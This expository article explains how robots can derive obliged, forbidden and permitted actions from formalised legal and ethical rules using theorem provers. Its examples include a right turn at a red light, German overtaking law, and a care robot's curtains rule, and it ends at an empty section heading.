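# Deriving permitted robot actions from legal rules by theorem proving

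## What it means to prove that a robot may act

A robot's designers can make its conduct depend on a proof. They write the rules that bind the robot as logical formulas, and the robot's software adds formulas that describe the present situation. A program called a theorem prover then works out which of the available actions the rules require, forbid or permit. The rules may come from a traffic code, a hospital's regulations or a list of moral principles. The method draws on machine ethics, the field of artificial intelligence and law, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Researchers are still developing the method. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in a logic designed for legal reasoning, and *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) starts from the requirement that an autonomous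 vehicle or an assistive robot determine which norms apply before it selects an action.

### Formulas, premises and proofs

A formula is a sentence in a fixed notation, so a machine can process it by its form alone. A premise is a formula the reasoner takes as given. A proof is a series of steps from the premises to a conclusion, each justified by a stated rule of inference.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, explain the idea with two premises: Mary loves Tom, and for any x and y, if x loves y then y loves x. To prove that Tom loves Mary, put Mary for x and Tom for y in the second premise. This gives "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary". The first premise supplies the "if" part, so the "then" part follows. Logicians call that last move modus ponens. (The proof in the paper supposes that Tom does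 not love Mary and derives a contradiction, but it uses the same two steps.)

A theorem prover is a program that searches for such a proof. The notation Φ ⊢ P means that the formula P has a proof from the set of premises Φ, and Φ ⊬ P means that it has none. One can show that P has no proof by finding a counter-model, a possible situation in which every premise holds and P does not. The prover never checks whether the premises are true. If Mary does not love Tom, the proof above is still valid, but its conclusion may be false. This matters for a robot because many of its premises come from its sensors.

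### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, or that defines what counts as what. Deontic logic writes O(p) for "p is obligatory", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted", where p describes an action or a state of affairs. Each operator can be defined using either of the others. An action is forbidden when the agent is obliged not to do it, so F(p) ≡ O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". In the simplest sense, an action is permitted when the agent has no obligation to refrain from it, so P(p) ≡ ¬O(¬p). Equivalently, an action is obligatory when the agent has no permission to omit it, so O(p) ≡ ¬P(¬p). Most norms are conditional, and O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q holds.

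An action can be both permitted and obligatory, so "permitted" here does not mean "optional". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five traditional statuses: obligatory, permitted, forbidden, omissible (what one need not do) and optional (what one may do or leave undone). A nursing robot that must bring a patient her medicine is normally also permitted to bring it, but it may not leave the task undone.

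Permission can be weak or strong. An action is weakly permitted when the prover cannot derive its prohibition, and strongly permitted when a norm expressly allows it. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) gives the pattern in symbols, which a hospital delivery robot can illustrate. Suppose one rule forbids the robot to enter a ward at night, and another permits it to enter when a nurse calls. By day no prohibition follows, so entering is weakly permitted. At night, without a call, the robot may not enter. If a nurse calls at night, the permission acts as an exception and blocks the prohibition, so entering is strongly permitted. The weak permission holds only as long as nobody has written a rule against entering by day.

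All the norms so far are regulative, meaning that they oblige, forbid or permit an action or a state. Constitutive norms instead have the form "in context c, x counts as y". They usually link a concrete description, such as moving one's legs in a certain way, to a more abstract one, such as entering. A robot needs them because its control software works with concrete movements, while legislators write about "entering", "proceeding" and "taking care".

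An old philosophical objection to using norms as premises is that, unlike declarative statements, they are neither true nor false. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, a 2025 paper on deontic logic in a form of logic programming, quotes the logician David Makinson, who calls norms "items of another kind". If "Do not enter" has no truth value, it is hard to see how anything could follow from it in the ordinary way. An engineer can answer this fairly easily by using the formula F(enter) for the statement that a particular set of rules forbids entering, which is true or false like any other statement. This leaves open whether the rules are good, but a theorem prover could not have settled that anyway. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* instead represents norms as constraints on the situations that the program accepts.

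### What goes in and what comes out

In the general scheme of Bringsjord and colleagues, the prover's input begins with the rule base, the full set of formalised norms. The designers add particular facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of the hospital where it works. They also add general truths that legislators would leave unstated, because a machine has no access to these until somebody supplies them. The paper's example is that "later than" is transitive, so if noon is later than ten and ten is later than eight, then noon is later than eight.

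The facts that change from moment to moment make up the situation description, the set of formulas stating what is true where the robot is now. In the system that Neufeld and colleagues built for an agent playing the video game Pac-Man, the software produces these formulas afresh at each step, together with a list of the moves available. It passes them with the norms to SPINdle, a theorem prover for the logic they use, and SPINdle returns a list of formulas, each with a tag that marks it as provable or not. A second piece of software turns the tags into verdicts on each action a:

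- if O(a) is provable, the action is obligatory;
- if O(¬a) is provable, the action is forbidden;
- if neither is provable, the action is weakly permitted.

The agent's ordinary decision procedure then picks from whatever the norms have left open.

A prover can also fail to determine whether an action is permitted. In that case, Bringsjord and colleagues want the robot to suspend its behaviour while human overseers settle the matter with the help of an interactive reasoning program. This is partly why they insist on proofs that people can follow. They say that the output of resolution, a technique many provers use, is generally impenetrable to anyone but specialists. They prefer natural deduction, which involves making a supposition and seeing what follows from it, as mathematicians and philosophers do.

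### From a citizenship statute to robots

Researchers ran law through theorem provers before they applied the idea to robots. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 act into rules of the form "A if B and C and ...", the form on which the programming language Prolog is based. They describe Prolog as a special-purpose theorem prover that is very efficient for certain simple kinds of theorem. Their first version of section 1(1) says roughly that x is a British citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the act came into force, and x has a parent who, on the date of x's birth, was a British citizen or settled in the country.

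A user could ask the program whether a man named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program worked backwards from that conclusion to the conditions for it, and prompted the user for any fact it could not derive. The user answered that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, that his father was William, that William had held the right of abode before the act took effect, and that Peter had never renounced his citizenship. The program then confirmed that Peter was a citizen under section 1.1. When given the command "how", it displayed the rule it had used and the conditions it had established.

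Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months of 1983 without expert legal help. By December, about 150 of the act's roughly 500 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues set out to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases, and expressly left aside the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Where the act used a vague phrase such as "good character", the program could only give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

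The Nationality Act was a convenient choice because it mostly defines who counts as a citizen, but a robot needs rules about what to do. Three years later, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski looked at the parts of the same act that do govern conduct. For example, section 40 says that the Secretary of State shall not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that keeping it would not be conducive to the public good. Kowalski treated this prohibition as a constraint, which is violated if the Secretary deprives someone of citizenship without being so satisfied. He also showed that adding the condition that the Secretary is so satisfied to every rule that would otherwise allow the act often has the same effect. He left the question of whether obligations could be handled in the same way for further research.

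The approach did not catch on among lawyers. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a newer programming language for statutes, reports that logic programming "never took hold in the industry" and attributes this to the difficulty of turning law into code and the social distance between lawyers and programmers. That assessment concerns commercial use, and research has continued. *Logical English for Law* (2023), from Imperial College, where the Nationality Act program originated, presents a restricted form of English that software translates into Prolog, with examples from Italian citizenship law and the US tax code.

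Bringsjord and colleagues applied the idea to robots. They argue that a robot should take an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic selected by humans, that the action is ethically permissible. People choose the ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture. The robot must then take only permissible actions and perform all the relevant obligatory ones, subject to ties and conflicts among them. Their test case is an imagined intensive care unit with two robots.

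They offer three reasons for using logic. Ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue from them by logic, so a logical formalisation stays close to the original. Logic has also worked very well in computer science. The third reason is about trust in software, which engineers can gain by testing it on many cases or by proving that it will behave as expected. Testing is inductive, so software can pass every trial and still fail the next time it is used. A valid proof guarantees that its conclusion is true if its premises are.

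That contrast seems broadly right, but it conflates two kinds of proof. Proving that an action is permissible now does not prove that the robot's software will always behave well. That would also require showing that the prover is sound and that the motors carry out only the actions that pass. The premise "the corridor is empty" comes from a camera, which engineers trust because they have tested it. Proof therefore replaces testing only for the step from rules and facts to a verdict. The paper does not claim that no other approach could work.

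Much of this literature discusses ethical codes, but Neufeld and colleagues hold that it also applies to law, because they think ethical and legal norms differ in their origin and not in the normative consequences they imply. This is plausible for the proof itself, since F(p) blocks an action in the same way whether the prohibition comes from a statute or an ethical code. It is less convincing for the work that comes before the proof, because a statute has an official wording, and courts have the authority to decide what that wording covers.

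### A right turn at a red light

Traffic law gives a compact example of the whole method. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses four norms:

1. Proceeding at a red light is forbidden.
2. Turning right at a red light is permitted, if it is safe to do so.
3. Turning right counts as proceeding.
4. Moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe.

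The first two are regulative and the last two constitutive. Suppose that a self-driving car stands at a red light and can wait, drive straight on or turn right. The verdicts depend on what is near the path of the turn:

| Action | Nothing within 1 m of the turning path | A cyclist within 1 m of the turning path |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | weakly permitted | weakly permitted |
| Drive straight on | forbidden | forbidden |
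| Turn right | strongly permitted | forbidden |

Waiting falls under none of the four norms, so no prohibition of it follows. Turning right counts as proceeding, which the first norm would forbid, but when the way is clear the express permission overrides that prohibition. When the cyclist is there, the turn counts as unsafe, so the permission does not apply and the prohibition stands. The third norm is necessary, though it looks pedantic, because it connects turning right with proceeding. Without it, the prover could not derive a prohibition even of the turn into the cyclist.

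Two entries in the table rest on premises that are not among the four norms. One premise is that driving straight on counts as proceeding. This is obvious to a human driver, but without it the prover cannot show that the car must not drive straight through the red light. The other is that an action is safe if the prover cannot show it to be unsafe. The right turn is permitted only with this premise, because the fourth norm gives one way of being unsafe, possibly among many, and no way of being safe. If a parked van hides the cyclist from the camera, she is missing from the situation description, and the premise allows the prover to derive permission to turn even though she is there.

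## Turning legal text into formulas

The four norms for the right turn were already short, separate sentences, and so easy to reason from. Statutes and codes are rarely written this way. One provision may contain several norms, and an exception may appear in a different article, so somebody has to rewrite the text before a theorem prover can use it. Libal and Pascucci (2019), in *Automated reasoning in normative detachment structures with ideal conditions*, describe this step as normalising the text, which turns often disconnected and ambiguous sentences into a structure with explicit relations between the statements. The designers then choose a logic and encode the result for a prover.

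### From a provision to a rule

In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) translate some of the UK Highway Code's junction rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog. Rule 171 is short enough to follow through the whole process. It requires drivers at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line to stop before the line and wait for a safe gap in traffic before setting off.

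The translator begins by finding the norms. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) point out in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that "must" signals an obligation in legal documents and "may" a permission. The Highway Code also uses "should", usually for advice. Breaking a "must" rule is a criminal offence, while ignoring a "should" rule carries no direct penalty but may count as evidence in court. Sartor and Wyner therefore use one predicate for "must" and another for "should". Writing both as O(p) would treat advice as a legal obligation. Rule 171 of the Highway Code contains two norms, one about stopping and one about waiting for a gap.

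The translator then separates the condition of each norm from its content, and chooses predicates for both. A predicate is a name for a property or relation, with places for the things it applies to. Sartor and Wyner's formula for rule 171, in slightly simplified notation, is

at(A, junction) ∧ sees(A, stop sign) ∧ sees(A, solid white line) → must(A, stop behind the line)

where A is any vehicle. Small choices matter here. In the Highway Code the obligation depends on whether the junction has a stop sign, but in the formula it depends on whether the vehicle sees one. If the camera misses the sign, the prover derives no obligation, though the law still imposes it. Sartor and Wyner assume that the output of the sensors can be trusted, and on that assumption the difference disappears. The norm about waiting for a safe gap has no counterpart in the formula at all. A car that stops behind the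 line and at once pulls out in front of a lorry has complied with everything the prover knows about.

The translation of rule 170 leaves out more. Under that rule, drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road into which or from which the driver is turning. In the Logical English version, a vehicle should give way to a pedestrian if the vehicle is at a junction and the pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross. This version omits the turn, so the same advice applies to a car driving straight on. It also omits the road, so if the situation description lists a woman waiting to cross three streets away, the prover will derive that the car should give way to her. Sartor and Wyner offer the formula only as a possible representation, and it would be easy to repair by adding one predicate for turning and another relating the pedestrian to the road. But the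 omissions are also easy to overlook, because human readers fill in the missing conditions without noticing.

Sartor and Wyner add to rule 171 the condition that there is no exception for the vehicle, and they list the exceptions in separate clauses. One clause covers emergency vehicles, and another covers any vehicle with a "justification", their term for the overall goal that gives a vehicle a reason to break a rule, such as rushing a patient to hospital. The clause accepts any justification, so merely being in a hurry would also exempt a car from stopping. A separate program, the validator, determines afterwards whether a violation deserves a penalty. This seems to treat two different cases as the same kind of exception, since an ambulance may lawfully pass the sign without stopping, but a driver in a hurry breaks the law and may or may not have an excuse. Sartor and Wyner describe their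 representation of violations as work in progress. They have run vehicles in simulation, but the paper gives no measurements.

Finally, the translator records where each formula came from. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law call a rule base isomorphic when its structure mirrors that of the text, ideally with one formula or block of formulas for each provision. Sartor and Wyner aim for a high degree of isomorphism and label each block with the number of its rule. If the government amends rule 171, a programmer then knows which lines to change, and a lawyer who doubts a verdict can trace the proof back to the wording of the rule.

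Isomorphism is hard to maintain when one provision changes the effect of many others. For example, article 34 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic exempts priority vehicles from the traffic rules, except for the duty in article 7 to avoid damage. Rizaldi and Althoff treat article 34 as a metarule, a rule about other rules. This avoids adding "and the vehicle is not a priority vehicle" to every other formula, which would require edits throughout the rule base if article 34 were amended. Defeasible deontic logic provides a general way to keep exceptions in separate formulas, because it lets one rule override another.

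### A care robot and the curtains

Sometimes no statute exists, and the designers have to write the rule before they can translate it. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for writing such rules, which they call SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure. Philosophers, lawyers and people who know the field identify high-level principles and list what the robot can do. They then write a preliminary rule and look for conflicts between it and the robot's capabilities. If they find one, they resolve it, refine the rule and look again.

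Townsend and colleagues' main example is a robot in a nursing home. By default, the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. The experts then add an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot does not open the curtains and explains why. But if the user is undressed and highly distressed, the robot opens them after all.

Troquard and colleagues show how to compile such a rule, that is, translate it systematically, into classical logic. They begin by removing an ambiguity. The user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user that it cannot, but the user is making a request and the robot is giving information, so the two need different predicates. They then assign a letter to each piece of information. Three letters stand for what the robot senses:

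- a: the user asks for the curtains to be opened;
- d: the user is dressed;
- h: the user is highly distressed.

Another three stand for obligations: o to open the curtains, n not to open them, and s to give the explanation.

The harder part is the word "unless". It is tempting to read "p unless q" as "p if and only if not q". Troquard and colleagues argue against this with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." One can add, without contradicting oneself, that she may attend remotely if she is in Rome. So the sentence suggests that she will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but this is not part of its meaning. They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "p unless q" as ¬q → p, which leaves open what happens when q is true. SLEEC rules close that gap with the words "in which case". The full pattern "p unless q, in which case r" becomes

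(¬q → p) ∧ (q → r).

Applying this twice to the curtains rule gives three formulas:

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

If an undressed, calm user asks the robot to open the curtains, the prover derives n and s, so the robot must leave them closed and explain why. If she is undressed and highly distressed, the prover derives o, so the robot must open them. The conditions already include the order of the exceptions, so the prover needs no special mechanism for exceptions, and engineers can use ordinary software for classical logic.

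The drawback is that the prover treats the letters o and n as unrelated, since they are defined as obligations only in the designers' notes. If two SLEEC rules together yielded both o and n, the prover would find no contradiction unless somebody had added the formula ¬(o ∧ n).

Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in Prolog and in answer set programming, another form of logic programming. The conditions look the same, but "not dressed" now means that the program cannot derive that the user is dressed. Suppose a calm user asks for the curtains and the robot has no information about her clothes. The prover can derive neither o nor n from the classical formulas. The logic program treats her as undressed and derives that the curtains must stay closed. Wrongly keeping the curtains closed is probably better than wrongly opening them, but this default comes from the choice of programming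 language, not from the experts who wrote the rule.

### Two translations that disagree

Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2024), in *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog*, translate the same rule into Datalog, a logic programming language. Their first version records that somebody has asked but not who, which makes no difference with one user. With two calm users, one dressed and one undressed, the program would derive both that the robot must open and that it must not open, whoever had asked. Their version for several users adds arguments to the predicate for the person asking and the window concerned.

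That version also has another exception at the end of the rule: unless the user is in a different room from the window, in which case the robot does not open the curtains and tells the user so. Mirani and colleagues rank the exceptions from last to first. The program checks the room, then distress, then clothing, and the first exception that applies settles the matter. Troquard and colleagues nest the exceptions, so that each one matters only if the one before it applies. For the original rule the two methods agree in every situation. For the longer rule they do not:

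| The user who asks | Exceptions nested | Last exception ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, same room | open | open |
| Dressed, different room | open | do not open |
| Undressed and calm, different room | do not open | do not open |
| Undressed and highly distressed, different room | do not open | do not open |

With nested exceptions, the exception about rooms never applies to a dressed user, because it sits inside the exception for distress, which sits inside the one for being undressed. So a dressed user sitting in the lounge could have the curtains opened in another resident's bedroom. The designers surely do not want that, so the ranking gives the better result for this rule. Troquard and colleagues mention another way to group the exceptions in a footnote. That grouping gives the same verdicts as the ranking.

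The disagreement arises because "unless" in English can attach to everything before it or only to the last part, and people usually work out which is meant from what would make sense. Neither group misread the rule, and Nicolas Troquard co-wrote both papers. If the experts who write a SLEEC rule do not specify the grouping, the programmer will choose one, perhaps without realizing it.

### German overtaking law in Isabelle/HOL

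People who translate traffic law into formulas can work from a real statute and from commentaries and court decisions that interpret it. Albert Rizaldi, Matthias Althoff and their colleagues in Munich have formalised parts of this law in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle is a theorem prover that checks mathematical proofs, and HOL is higher-order logic, which can express statements about functions, such as a car's speed over time.

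Rizaldi and Althoff began with the Vienna Convention's rules for motorways. They took the rules from a list that other researchers had simplified and paraphrased, and noted the corresponding article beside each one. For the duty to avoid damage, they represented each vehicle as a set of points and required that this set never overlap with the road boundaries or another vehicle. They decided against deontic logic because they wanted a specification for checking a vehicle's behaviour, and they considered deontic logic more suitable for proving that a legal sentence follows from other legal facts and concepts.

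Here, researchers use the theorem prover beforehand, to prove the correctness of the program that checks a recorded or planned drive. In a system such as SPINdle, the prover instead derives verdicts while the agent is acting.

In later work with legal scholars from Würzburg, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, turned to the German rules on overtaking. They distinguish codification, which gives a rule its logical form, from concretisation, which defines the words in it. For codification they use linear temporal logic, in which G(p) means that p is true at every moment. Three sentences of section 5(4) of the German traffic code become three formulas:

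| Duty in section 5(4) | Formula |
|---|---|
| Do not endanger a following road user when moving to the left lane | G(begin-overtaking → sd-rear) |
| Return to the right lane as soon as possible | G(merging ↔ safe-to-return) |
| Do not obstruct the road user being overtaken | G(finish-overtaking → sd-rear) |

The predicate sd-rear means that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle behind it. The first formula is based on case law and commentaries, which allow a driver to move out even if a following car then has to slow down, as long as that car can do so safely. The third formula is more doubtful. According to the paper's legal analysis, a car returning to the right lane must not force others to brake, but a safe distance only ensures that the driver behind can avoid a collision. An overtaking car that slows down as it merges could keep a safe distance and still make the driver behind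 brake.

Rizaldi and colleagues first define overtaking precisely. Their checker detects four moments: when the car touches the lane divider, is completely in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is completely back in its original lane. They prove in Isabelle that the checker finds these moments correctly from the car's recorded positions.

Rizaldi and colleagues tested the formulas on one simulated drive produced by an existing controller for autonomous vehicles. The controlled car pulls out to pass a slower one while a third car approaches from behind in the left lane. The controlled car is back in the right lane after 8.4 seconds. The drive satisfied the formulas about endangering and obstructing others but failed the one about returning as soon as possible. When they weakened that formula to G(merging → safe-to-return), the drive satisfied it.

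The problem may lie more in the formula than in the car's driving. In the paper, "merging" is the single moment when the car starts to return, but returning normally stays safe for some time. If returning is still safe one step later, the two sides of ↔ no longer match and the formula is false, so almost any normal overtaking manoeuvre would fail. The weakened formula is too permissive, because it requires only that the car not return before it is safe. A car that stayed in the left lane for the rest of its journey would satisfy it, so "as soon as possible" would have no effect. Rizaldi and colleagues point to signal temporal logic as a way to require the return within a set time, which someone would have to choose.

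### Making "safe distance" exact

The Vienna Convention requires a safe distance between vehicles but doesn't define how large it is. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) defines this distance, and the 2017 paper extends the definition to allow for reaction time. The definition is based on the law's idea that if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, the one behind must be able to stop without hitting it.

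Let the car in front travel at speed v₁ and brake at rate b₁, and let the car behind travel at v₂ and brake at b₂. The driver behind takes δ seconds to react and keeps going at the same speed during that time. The front car needs v₁²/2b₁ metres to stop. The rear car covers v₂δ metres before it brakes and another v₂²/2b₂ while braking. It will come to rest behind the front car if the initial gap d satisfies

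d > v₂δ + v₂²/2b₂ − v₁²/2b₁.

In the simulated drive, the reaction time is 1 second and every car can brake at 8 m/s². A car travelling at 16.7 m/s behind one travelling at 11.1 m/s would need a gap of 16.7 + 17.4 − 7.7 = 26.4 metres.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. If the rear car brakes harder than the front one, it can hit the front car even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. For this case Rizaldi and colleagues derive a larger safe distance. They distinguish five cases, according to where the rear car would stop, and combine the results in a checker. They prove in Isabelle that the checker is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts exactly those distances at which no collision would follow.

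This definition is exact enough that an engineer can build to it and a court could apply it to the data from a crash. But the law does not specify the reaction time or the braking rates. On a slippery road where both cars can brake at only 4 m/s², the same two cars would need 36.2 metres instead of 26.4. The proof is valid for either distance, so whoever sets the braking rate decides how much distance the car must keep.

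The proof also covers only the rules that somebody has formalised. The simulated drive starts at the speeds just given, with the car's position 19 metres behind that of the slower car, which is well short of 26.4 metres. The three formulas concern only the vehicle behind the car, so a drive can pass every check on overtaking while the car is following too closely.

Other traffic rules need the same treatment before a machine can apply them. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) list "approaching traffic", "clear view" and "safely overtake" among the vague expressions in Queensland's overtaking rules, and consider it almost impossible for an autonomous vehicle to follow such rules without further interpretation. The same group has built a compliance checker that identifies which rules and expressions need interpreting, encodes the rules in defeasible deontic logic and compares them with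 a vehicle's behaviour and surroundings. They ran 40 experiments on eight realistic traffic scenarios and found the results promising. Such tests can expose a bad interpretation of "clear view" if the outcome of at least one scenario depends on it.

### Why a proof cannot reveal a mistranslated rule

A theorem prover works on the form of the formulas it receives, so it cannot check whether a formula means the same as a legal provision. That check requires understanding the provision's English or German text, which the prover does not have. Proving the formula equivalent to a second formula that states the provision's true meaning would not remove the problem, because somebody would have to translate the second formula from the text as well.

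The names of predicates make no difference to the prover. In Mirani and colleagues' first Datalog program, the rule is about curtains, but the robot's obligation is to open the "window". This mistake doesn't affect any derivation, and would matter only when an engineer connected the predicate to the robot's arm.

Proofs about definitions have the same limit. According to Rizaldi and colleagues' description, if a car moves to the left lane and never returns, their program discards the first two moments and records no overtaking. Under that definition, a car that pulls out dangerously close in front of another, passes a lorry and stays in the left lane has not begun to overtake, so it satisfies the formula about endangering others. In a table, the paper also describes sd-rear as covering the vehicle behind on all lanes, but the later definition concerns the vehicle in the left lane. Under the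 later definition, the rule against obstructing the overtaken car would check the distance to the wrong car, since the overtaken car is in the right lane. The theorem about safe distance would be true under either definition.

A prover can still help people find mistakes. It can show that two rules contradict each other, and it can derive what a rule implies in particular cases. Troquard and colleagues check that when a dressed, highly distressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot is obliged to open them and has no obligation to keep them closed or explain. This check is useful because a person already knows the right answer. It would have missed the problem with different rooms unless somebody had thought to ask about a dressed user in the lounge.

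Language models can also draft formulas from legal text, and their drafts need the same scrutiny. Software can confirm that a formula is well formed and that the prover accepts it, but the version of rule 170 without turning would pass both tests. To measure a model's accuracy, it is probably better to have lawyers write down concrete cases with the verdicts they expect, and then run the model's formulas on those cases, than to compare its output with a correct translation, because careful translations can disagree. The two translations of the curtains rule, for example, give different verdicts once the rule has a third exception.

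*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* describes keeping digital rules faithful to the original intent as a significant, unresolved problem. It proposes combining model checking, which searches a system's possible behaviours for violations of a property, with equivalence verification. Equivalence checks are most useful when two people have translated the same provision independently. If the formulas differ, the prover can produce a situation in which they give different verdicts, such as the dressed user in the lounge, and a lawyer can decide which verdict is right. The check can't detect a mistake that both translators made, because their formulas still agree.

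## Describing the situation and the effects of actions

The prover needs facts to apply even a well-translated rule. A robot's sensors supply numbers, such as a distance in metres, while the rules use terms such as "proceeding" and "unsafe". Software has to turn the numbers into formulas that use those terms several times a second.

### From sensor readings to legal terms

Roboticists usually describe the robot's situation with a labelling function. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, write it as L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of states the robot can be in, AP is a list of atomic propositions (statements that are true or false and have no simpler statements as parts), and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. For each state, L gives the propositions that are true there, and the rest count as false. Their example is a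 robot on an office floor with eight propositions, including kitchen, lab, charger and wifi. At its charging station the robot has the label {lab, charger, wifi}, so "the robot is in the kitchen" is false. Propositions can also describe the surroundings, such as whether a cup is on the table or whether the robot is at a safe distance from a human.

Constitutive norms connect these labels to the terms the law uses. For example, the permission to turn right at a red light depends on whether the turn is unsafe, and under one norm, moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe. If the label contains "near", meaning that an object lies within 1 m of the turning path, the prover derives that the turn is unsafe.

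The designers have to decide where to put the 1 m threshold. The labelling software can make the comparison and pass on only "near", or it can pass on the distance and leave the comparison to a rule. The verdict is the same either way, but a number with legal consequences seems better placed in the rule base. If the threshold is in the labelling software, a lawyer who reads the rule base will not see it, and a programmer might change it to 0.8 m to stop the car hesitating.

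A labelling function applies to the robot's actual state, which the robot never observes directly. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) therefore keeps the labelling function separate from an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in a given state. In practice a robot estimates its state from its observations and labels the estimate, so the labels may be wrong if the estimate is wrong.

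### A cyclist at 1.1 metres

Suppose the car at the red light measures 1.1 m between its turning path and a cyclist, with an error of up to 0.2 m either way. The true distance is then between 0.9 m and 1.3 m. Tumova and colleagues write comparisons with a threshold as predicates of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a margin that can be positive or negative. For a threshold of 1 m, μ is the distance minus 1 m. The measured margin is +0.1 m, but the true margin could be anything from −0.1 m to +0.3 m.

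If the software uses the measured value, "near" is false, the prover cannot derive that the turn is unsafe, and turning right is strongly permitted. If the cyclist is actually 0.9 m away, "near" should be true and the turn is forbidden. Both derivations are valid, but the proof of the permission does not show that the measured distance exceeded the threshold for "near" by only half the possible error.

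One remedy is to subtract the possible error from the reading before making the comparison:

| Reading | True distance | Turn right, using the reading as it is | Turn right, after subtracting 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.5 to 0.9 m | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1.1 m | 0.9 to 1.3 m | permitted | forbidden |
| 1.3 m | 1.1 to 1.5 m | permitted | permitted |

The car will now sometimes wait for a cyclist who is 1.3 m away, although the norms would permit it to turn. This does little harm at a red light, where waiting is allowed anyway.

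The remedy also assumes that the error never exceeds 0.2 m, but real sensor errors often have no such limit. If they instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the car knows nothing else about where the cyclist is, a reading of 1.1 m leaves a probability of about 31% that she is within 1 m. To bring this below 1%, the car would need a reading of about 1.47 m. As Tumova and colleagues point out, when the noise is random, the requirements or the guarantees have to be probabilistic as well. Somebody must then decide whether 1% is acceptable, since the four norms contain no such threshold. Designers can also write requirements about the uncertainty itself. One example in the survey makes a robot slow down whenever its uncertainty about its own position exceeds a set level.

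Perception software can be uncertain about what an object is as well as where it is. According to *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025), one earlier method turns probable labels into certain ones using thresholds that the user sets. The paper also notes that under some other methods a robot can wait forever because it wrongly treats a label as present. *Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2026) instead keeps the uncertainty about labels inside the planning problem. A prover that reasons from plain formulas can't do that, because a formula is either in the situation description or not.

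### What an action changes

Many rules forbid an action because of its effects, so even a perfect description of the present is often not enough to apply them. Suppose a hospital forbids blocking fire doors, and a robot is about to park a trolley in front of one. The door is clear now, so the current facts contain no violation. The prover has to work out what will be true after the robot parks the trolley.

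John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions and their effects, in 1969. It treats a situation as a history of actions. The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, and do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A fluent is a property that can change, and it takes a situation as an argument. For example, Blocked(s) means that the fire door is blocked in situation s.

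To describe an action, the designers state its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and its effects. The robot can park the trolley only if it has one, and afterwards the door is blocked. The prover also needs premises about what stays the same. Parking the trolley doesn't wake the patient in the next room or move the medicine out of its drawer, but the prover can derive nothing about the patient or the medicine in the new situation unless some premise covers them. With 50 actions and 100 fluents, the designers might have to write nearly 5,000 statements that a particular action doesn't change a particular fluent. The frame problem is the difficulty of representing what doesn't change without writing out all these statements.

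Raymond Reiter published a widely used solution in 1991. For each fluent, the designers write a single successor state axiom that lists everything that can change it. For the fire door it could be

Blocked(do(a, s)) ≡ a = park ∨ (Blocked(s) ∧ a ≠ remove).

Under this axiom, the door is blocked after an action exactly when the action was parking the trolley there, or when the door was already blocked and the action was not removing the trolley. The axiom implies that no other action affects the door, so waking patients and opening drawers need no separate statements. If the door is clear in S₀, the prover derives Blocked(do(park, S₀)), and the hospital's rule then excludes parking.

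The axiom works only if its list of causes is complete. If a porter leaves a bed in front of the door and the axiom doesn't list that action, the robot will keep deriving that the door is clear until its sensors correct it. Under a sample axiom in Claßen and Delgrande (2020), *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, a person is hungry after an action exactly when they were hungry before it and the action was not eating pizza. This is fine as an illustration, but it implies that eating soup never ends hunger and that a person who is full never becomes hungry again.

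### Obligations on complex actions

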